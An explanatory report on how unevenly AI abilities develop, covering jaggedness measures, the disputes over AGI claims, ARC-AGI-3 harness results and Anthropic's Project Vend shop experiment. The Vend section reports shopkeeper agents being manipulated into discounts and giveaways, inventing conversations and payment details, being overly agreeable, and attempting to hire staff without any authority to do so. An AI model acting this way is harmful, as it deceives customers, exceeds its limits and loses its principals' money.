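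| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, 13.20 − 6.24 = 6.96, and dividing by 3.5 gives 1.99. In visual reasoning, 41 − 64.2 = −23.2, and dividing by 22.8 gives −1.02. The average is 0.49, and each value lies 1.50 from it, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average is 1.38 and the index, calculated the same way, is 0.91. The newer model is better overall and also smoother, with an index about 0.60 lower.

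With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. The example shows that a model can improve and become smoother at once, in this case because visual reasoning rose by 1.49 standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.30. It can't show that Gemini as a whole became smoother, and Morris and colleagues present it only as an illustration of the method.

Adding a third task could reverse this result. If the task were remembering last week's instructions, for example, and both models scored −2 on it, the index would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would then be the more jagged of the two, because it improved on the other tasks but not on this one. Whether AI is becoming smoother can therefore depend on whether the list includes tasks on which nothing has improved.

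The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The human scores in mathematics come from people good enough to enter a selective competition, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while those for the visual tasks come from a more ordinary sample. Most adults would solve very few of the competition problems, so compared with them, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. That would raise the indices to 2.01 and 1.26 and hide the newer model's progress in mathematics.

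Because of clipping, a system that passed the upper limit on every task would have an index of zero, and so would one that was equally incompetent at every task. The index therefore has to be read together with the capability floor, which Morris and colleagues use to define a system's level of AGI. They expect the frontier to remain jagged, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its deficits. They also suggest that a jagged system would leave people with work they do better, whereas a smooth one might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than a person, and then replace people wholesale.

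### Matching profiles to jobs

An employer needs to know whether a job requires the abilities that a system is weak in. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to measure what a system can do and what a job requires on the same list of abilities. They compare the idea to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar.

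To find how high the bar was, they took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of each of 18 mental capabilities. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight groups. A statistical model then estimated each AI system's level on each group from the questions the system got right and wrong.

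The team profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, the strongest of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six had similar strengths and weaknesses. They did best on factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and worst on planning, reasoning about tools and causes, and keeping track of objects. The better systems outperformed the others mainly in planning and combining information, and hardly at all in knowledge or language.

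For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming, picked the five activities that mattered most in their jobs. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The researchers used these points as weights and took a weighted geometric mean of each system's capabilities, which penalises low levels more than an ordinary average does. If a task needs two capabilities equally and a system has levels of 16 and 1, the ordinary average is 8.5, the geometric mean is 4 and the minimum is 1. The right measure depends on how far strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another in that job.

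Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and the order of the others barely changed from one activity to the next. Prunty and colleagues explain that nearly every activity draws on the same core of planning, memory, knowledge and language. This result fits poorly with the idea of AI as a gifted specialist. A manager can keep a human specialist away from the tasks he does badly, but if an AI's weak point is planning, and almost all work requires planning, giving it different tasks would rarely avoid the weakness.

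The method was more useful for choosing among tasks than among systems. After accounting for each activity's importance to employees, the best candidates for AI were research, administration and data analysis. At one company that supplied its own data, the activities that looked most promising were communication and research, while problem solving and computer use were important but still beyond most of the systems.

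These scores are comparative and don't give the odds that a system will succeed. Employees rated how important a capability is, not how much of it a task demands. The benchmarks were mostly text, and the team tested the models without the memory and tools a working agent would have. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026. The study is best used to choose what to pilot.

### Why some abilities lag

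Prunty and colleagues found that social cognition was one of AI's strengths, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists social reasoning and emotional intelligence among the things AI still lacks. The tests may explain part of the difference. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model can pass a written test of understanding other minds because it has seen many similar tests in training, and that it may not do as well in a new situation. Their finding weakens the idea that AI has poor social judgement but doesn't disprove it.

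Mineault and colleagues think that models are uneven because their training data records what people did but leaves out much of the thinking behind it. Text contains many finished arguments but far less of the private process by which someone notices a mistake and changes course. The benchmarks that companies publish when they release models rarely test for this process.

Their example is a small web application for practising chess endgames. Leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board but kept supplying illegal positions, even though the program already included a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked that the application let someone practise chess. The authors concede that a later release may fix this fault.

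They propose collecting data on the process itself, including recordings of people thinking aloud, eye movements and brain activity. If they are right about the cause, more computing power alone will not close these gaps quickly, because someone has to gather the missing data from people. That would favour the uneven forecast. But models might also learn to monitor themselves by practising on long tasks, without anyone recording how humans do it. The paper gives much more reason to think that human data would help than to think that it is the only way.

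### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The argument over definitions became public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets this as a claim about history, that people may later date the era from Astra, much as they date the smartphone era from phones that now look primitive. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. In a separate interview he went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

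Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, put it more bluntly on 6 September, writing that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips that Nvidia sells. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. TechSpot points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year; the first cited the popularity of AI agents.

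Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang obviously did, but that doesn't make his claim false. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's better objection, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Marcus was more positive about the model, Astra. In an early reaction that gleem shared on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it pretty impressive and, by many reports, a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated that it builds explicit symbolic models of the world, an approach he had championed for years.

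In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard. It compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. The Society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and Astra had not been tested on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

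The Society also points out that abilities spread across several systems do not add up to one system that has them all. This matters because the two forecasts disagree about what a single system can do. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Independent experts had yet to confirm the solution when the Society wrote.

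Marcus referred Huang to ten tasks that he had set with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in a bet that runs to the end of 2027. An AI would have to:

- follow a new film, explaining the plot and the characters' motives;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without inventing facts;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
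- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Success at eight or more would count as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair for the last three tasks, which very few people could manage, and a system that did the other seven would still need one of them to reach eight. The test therefore requires more than the working definition here, and much more than the definition Marcus himself co-signed, which takes an educated adult as its standard.

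Forrester's own bar has the opposite fault. Using criteria it published in August 2025, Forrester says that AGI is here but "barely competent". The first of its four stages requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system could be very useful, but it is hard to see what is general about it. Forrester also finds that Astra's learning ends with each session and that it cannot build up shared context over months as a colleague does. If a tester refused to count external notes as memory, this gap would limit Astra to about 90 per cent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, even with full marks elsewhere.

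The disagreement could have continued even if a model had crossed the threshold, contrary to what Huxiu argues, because people who use different definitions can agree on a system's abilities and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Most of the participants in September agreed that Astra was a large advance and that it had gaps. Brockman's claim is easiest to defend if an AGI may have such gaps, in which case the first AGI largely matches the uneven forecast. Under a definition that covers every task, Astra is not AGI and the all-round forecast remains untested.

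### 97.6 per cent and 41.4 per cent

Two of the results that AGI Society collected from OpenAI show the gaps in Astra's abilities most clearly. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) describes as closer to real office processes. It also scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around the model and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own.

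Wu concludes that Astra approaches or exceeds human performance when the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but still fails often when a process is long and the goal is vague. This agrees with Toner's explanation of why abilities arrive unevenly. Wu's conclusion is probably right, but the two percentages alone do not establish it, because neither comes with a human score.

Under the method of Morris and colleagues, Astra would reach the upper limit of 3 on Tier 4, because nearly everybody would score close to zero there. Its position on AutomationBench would depend on how well office workers do. If they averaged 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, Astra would be at −2.57 and the jaggedness index for the pair would be 2.79. If they averaged 35 per cent with the same spread, Astra would be at 0.43 and the index would fall to 1.29. Astra would therefore beat most people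 at both mathematics and office work in the second case, but only at mathematics in the first.

The length of a task could by itself explain part of a low score. Coey calculates that a system that gets each of ten steps right 91.6 per cent of the time will complete the whole sequence only about 41 per cent of the time. If that is what happens on AutomationBench, modest gains in reliability would raise the score quickly, and the gap is smaller than it looks. If the system instead fails nearly every time at one particular step, such as working out which of two conflicting instructions applies, the gap is more serious and a person may need to take over that step.

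How quickly success declines as tasks get longer gives some indication of how well a model recovers from errors. Mineault and colleagues measure a task's length by how long it takes a person, then divide the length a model completes 80 per cent of the time by the length it completes half the time. This ratio would be about 0.3 if the risk of failure were the same at every moment. It has been about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards, and is 0.04 for people. So if a model and a person both succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, the model's success rate falls to half at about five hours and the person's at about 25. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models completed half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed the same. Models had become much better at each step without becoming much better at recovering from errors.

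Huxiu gives figures for GPT-6 of 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, and cites the drop as proof that the model is far from general. That drop is a severe limit for an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five. But the ratio of the second figure to the first is about 0.1, which on Mineault's measure is closer to the human pattern than earlier models were. The weakness that Mineault and colleagues describe may have started to shrink, though one estimate for one model is thin evidence.

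All of these figures are for the September release of Astra. By December 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and one release's scores are a poor guide to how the next will perform. A firm that wants to compare a current model with its staff could give the same sample of its own work to the model and to several employees, then grade the results without knowing who produced them. This would provide the human baseline missing from the launch figures, for the tasks the firm cares about.

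## Puzzle games without instructions

One of Astra's launch results did come with a human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. Players get no rules or stated goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the games were released. By November the top score was 100 per cent, and people still disagree about why it rose.

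The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently. That is a standard for learning, while this report's working definition is about the quality of finished work. Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old might meet the foundation's standard long before doing any job as well as an expert.

### How the games and the scoring work

At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare the player to a physicist because the player has to guess what the squares represent, what each action does and what counts as winning, then revise those guesses as the game responds. Each game has several levels, and a later one may depend on a rule the player could ignore in the first.

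To set a human baseline, the foundation paid about 500 members of the public to play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI gets full marks for a level if it takes no more actions than the baseline, and fewer marks if it takes more. Counting actions penalises a program that tries everything until something works.

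A score of 100 per cent is well above typical human performance. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, and a perfect score requires matching it on every level of every game. The claim that humans can solve all the games means only that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the human games that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

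### A bucket, some paint and a target

The game code-named cd82 has a target picture in the top left corner and a container of paint. One action rotates the container and another dips or pours the paint. To win, the player turns the container the right way, dips it, and repeats until the painted area matches the target.

By its fourth step, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had worked out that one button rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another release paint. But it never combined the two actions into a plan for copying the target, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, because it mistook the game for a simulation of falling sand or for Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour.

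Both attempts come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 replays from May 2026. Models most often failed as Opus did with the paint, by noticing what an action does without seeing what it is for. They also kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept to its theory, which the easy win seemed to confirm, and never recovered.

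The two models had similarly low scores, 0.18 and 0.43 per cent, but a manager would have to correct them in opposite ways. Opus settled on a theory too early and acted on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea among many others but failed to commit to it.

### What two settings changed

In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. It scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts and blamed much of the model's confusion on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

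ARC Prize had built a minimal harness so that it could compare companies' models on equal terms. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text as before. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

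The comparison with people supports OpenAI's complaint. Human testers had no notepad, but they didn't lose their memory of the plan after each move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features a company designed for its own model.

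| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site. The autumn figures combine the list in ARC Prize's *Results* with the results the foundation announced on 4 December, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The ranking depends on the harness, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads only when it uses its maker's memory features and Claude Fable 5.2 leads otherwise.

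### In the model or in its memory?

After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) correctly objects that Astra's figure comes from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, but the title overstates the harness's role. With the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. Sol had gained 25 points on the public games from similar settings, so the model and the harness both account for a large part of the change.

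With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, even with reasoning set to "none". That last run should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's other features, such as compaction, probably account for much of the improvement. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

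Outside developers had already achieved much higher scores with older models. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes a model write down a game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games this way, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99 per cent. Some of that gain came from replaying any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Developers could also study the public games while they designed their harnesses.

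Even so, Sol scored 13, 38 or 95 per cent on the same games in the same month. It must already have had much of the ability to infer a rule, but lacked a reliable way to keep and test what it inferred. This is close to what Aschenbrenner means by "hobbling". But besides memory, Schema imposed a method of investigation that people had worked out, much as a manager might for a bright recruit who jumps to conclusions.

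By September, the model was supplying much of that method. Under the standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for noting where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and finally one to compare its predictions with what it saw. We can't tell from the scores whether this habit came from broad training or from practice on similar puzzles. If it came from practice, Sutskever's worry about models that train for the test would apply here too.

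Astra, using the adapter at its highest reasoning level, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games. Instead, models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

### The models that still fail

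Many smaller or cheaper models have made little progress on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's list, the October versions of Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview score 2.8, 5.8, 0.4 and 0.2 per cent respectively. Results on older tests would not have predicted this. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of static visual puzzles, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 82 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 84 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72 per cent.

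ARC Prize gives one figure per model in that list without naming the harness, so part of this difference may again come from memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how well an open model can perform with a good setup. Frieder compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to run on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agents tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they could reread. The system scored 75.6 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. One entry also used weights that Frieder had trained further. The paper credits many small choices rather than any single one.

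Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.6 per cent on the final hidden games, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a coding agent by Sergey Rodionov that scored 99 per cent on the 25 public games in July at a cost of $400, or $16 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

For someone choosing a system, a low score with bare software is weak evidence that a model can't do a job, because the software may be discarding what the model learns. But a firm that buys a cheap model because it did well on familiar puzzles may find that the model can't use an internal tool it has never seen.

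### How training can leave a hole

GPT-5.5 mistook a painting game for falling sand, and memory does not explain the error. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a very small model from scratch to show how gaps like this can come from the training data.

The task was the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia turned it into a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. Each "sentence" gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then lists the tiles in the order they move.

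Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a standard algorithm, and trained a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol. Before training, the model's moves were random and mostly impossible. After training, it solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the algorithm. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

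Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

This happened because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A million training boards would contain about 0.3 such boards on average, so the model had probably never started from one. Its training included many nearly solved boards, since every solution passes through them, but only after a long series of moves. Its skill at finishing puzzles evidently did not carry over to puzzles that started nearly solved.

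The test set had the same gap, because 3,000 random boards have only about one chance in a thousand of including one within 20 moves of the solution. Bhatia could have reported 99.9 per cent without discovering the problem. Gans's model of hidden gaps likewise implies that a firm should test a few cases so easy that nobody would normally think to include them.

Once someone knows about this gap, the obvious fix is to add easy boards to the training data. Large models learn from far more varied material, and many also practise by trial and error and can reason before they answer. Bhatia's puzzle shows one way unevenness can arise, but we can't tell from it how much of the unevenness in Astra has the same cause.

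### Sudden jumps, and two drawings of the future

The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem, which he called a "reverse salient". Mollick applies the term to AI on One Useful Thing, arguing that AI laboratories concentrate on such problems, so progress seems to stop and then comes all at once.

Mollick's example, from December 2025, is slide presentations. Models could already read a book and plan a good summary, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw a whole slide as a picture. Models had been able to do the rest of the work for more than a year, so this one improvement made the complete task possible. Mollick suggested that memory might be the next bottleneck.

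ARC-AGI-3 fits this account well. GPT-5.5 scored slightly less in May than the best model had in March, so models appeared to be making no progress. Four months later, Astra had nearly solved the test. Flat scores are therefore poor evidence that a gap will last. However, the jump was less abrupt than OpenAI's models alone suggest, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent in late July.

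Some bottlenecks lie outside the model. Mollick points out that faster drug discovery still has to wait for clinical trials, which need patients and time. He also describes a project in which GPT-4.1 redid 12 Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence, in two days instead of an estimated 12 years of human work. The system could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, a problem that an email account might have solved but a more capable model would not have. This caused less than 1 per cent of its errors, but a person still had to step in.

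Mollick discusses two drawings that illustrate the disagreement about AGI. Tomas Pueyo drew human ability as a shape that hardly changes and AI as a jagged shape that grows until it covers the human one completely. AI would still be better at some things than at others, but it would be better than people at all of them. Colin Fraser drew shapes that overlap only in part, so that AI is far beyond people in some areas and falls well short of them, or has no ability at all, in others.

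Pueyo's picture requires AI to improve at every task, not just rapidly on average. If an AI doubled its skill at a task every year, it would pass human level in a little over two years if it started at 20 per cent of that level, and in nearly seven if it started at 1 per cent. It would never reach human level at a task on which it made no progress. Fraser's picture is right if some tasks continue to show no progress. Long-term memory storage showed none between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in the profiles by Hendrycks and colleagues.

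Pueyo has been right so far about the kinds of tasks ARC-AGI-3 covers. AI's abilities grew to cover people's within eight months, in an area chosen because people were far ahead. Compaction helps a model remember what it did earlier in the same game, but these games don't test whether it can remember what a client said last month, as a colleague must. That requires continual learning or a good substitute.

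### Closed games and open work

ARC Prize said when it launched the games that solving them would not prove that a system is AGI, and repeated this when Astra solved them. The games have fixed rules, the same action always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Real work often has none of these features. Learning almost any new video game is also only one of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage, and small, turn-based puzzles cover only part of that task.

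A closed test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the month Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI noted that Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. Sol played those games with better harnesses, and Pokémon had decades of published advice. An employer could have learned little from the game results or the ARC-AGI-3 score about how Sol would handle the firm's own software.

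Astra mastered ARC Prize's games but, at the same launch, scored well under half on AutomationBench, which tests office processes. In May, ARC Prize had argued that its games make the same demands as unfamiliar websites, internal tools and workflows, and that agents would fail there in the same ways. Learning how an unfamiliar system works may be necessary for office work, but other things are evidently holding Astra back.

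The office result is better evidence for gaps in the first AGI than any of the scores below 1 per cent in March, because it shows a weakness that remained after developers repaired the one behind those scores, which took them only months. It does not show that the remaining weakness will last any longer. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal, and laboratories will presumably work on those next. Mollick's own example of a humble task that clever models failed at was running a vending machine, where the rules are simple to state but customers, suppliers and prices keep changing.

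## A language model running a shop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried a real version of this task in the spring of 2025. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran the experiment with Anthropic and restocked it. A shop tests abilities that puzzle games leave out, because customers can lie, suppliers bargain and a bad decision may cost money weeks later.

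### What Claudius controlled

Anthropic nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius and told it to make a profit without letting its balance fall below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and email Andon's staff, who did physical work for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers. The shop's full history was too long for Claudius to process at once, so it kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow.

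Claudius did some of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It turned a customer's suggestion about pre-orders into a "Custom Concierge" service, and it refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But the business lost money, and Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run vending machines.

### Why the shop lost money

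One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It could have found the price in seconds, but it lacked a procedure that a shop assistant would learn in the first week, to check what an item costs and accept a good offer.

The same procedure would have prevented the largest loss. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without research, bought a lot of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

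Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Claudius could recognise dangerous requests, but it lacked the social judgement to recognise self-interested ones.

Claudius's poor memory made this worse. An employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

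Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, an error that a fixed record of the payment details would have prevented. On 31 March it did something stranger. It invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or exactly how Claudius recovered. The lack of a checklist or a particular fact doesn't explain the episode well, and a human specialist with poor social skills would be very unlikely to behave this way.

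Most of these losses therefore came from missing procedures, and only the discounts clearly fit the comparison with a gifted but awkward specialist. Even the discounts fit it imperfectly, because people usually imagine such a specialist as blunt, and Claudius was too agreeable. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to say yes.

### New models, tools and a chief executive

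Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (December 2025) describes a business that was doing much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5. It had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

Several new tools addressed the earlier failures. The inventory system showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a customer database kept track of orders, and payment links let it collect money before it bought anything. It could also set itself reminders and compare prices in a web browser. Anthropic still did not let it pay suppliers, so that a person had to check every purchase.

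Anthropic says fixed procedures were among the most effective changes. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such rules to institutional memory. They also work even if the model has forgotten, or never understood, why they exist.

A supervising agent was less useful. Anthropic appointed a second Claude model, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable.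 One of its messages gives a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and noted that Cash and Claudius shared blind spots because they were the same underlying model. This makes it harder for AI managers to cover the gaps of AI workers, since a second copy of a model can catch random mistakes but will tend to miss whatever the first copy misses systematically. Another agent, Clothius, did better with the separate job of designing custom clothing and other merchandise. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

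Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

### Onions, thieves and a newsroom

Staff who still wanted to cause trouble found new ways to do it. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. They lacked the habit of checking whether an unusual contract is legal, since the law is easy to find.

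When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. In a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to restore Cash as chief executive.

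Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the set-up. Futurism reports that the agent running the newsroom's machine started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked it into giving away the console, the fish and the rest of its stock. The procedures that had made the office shop profitable evidently did not protect the agent from people whose job was to find its weak points.

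### A simulated year in business

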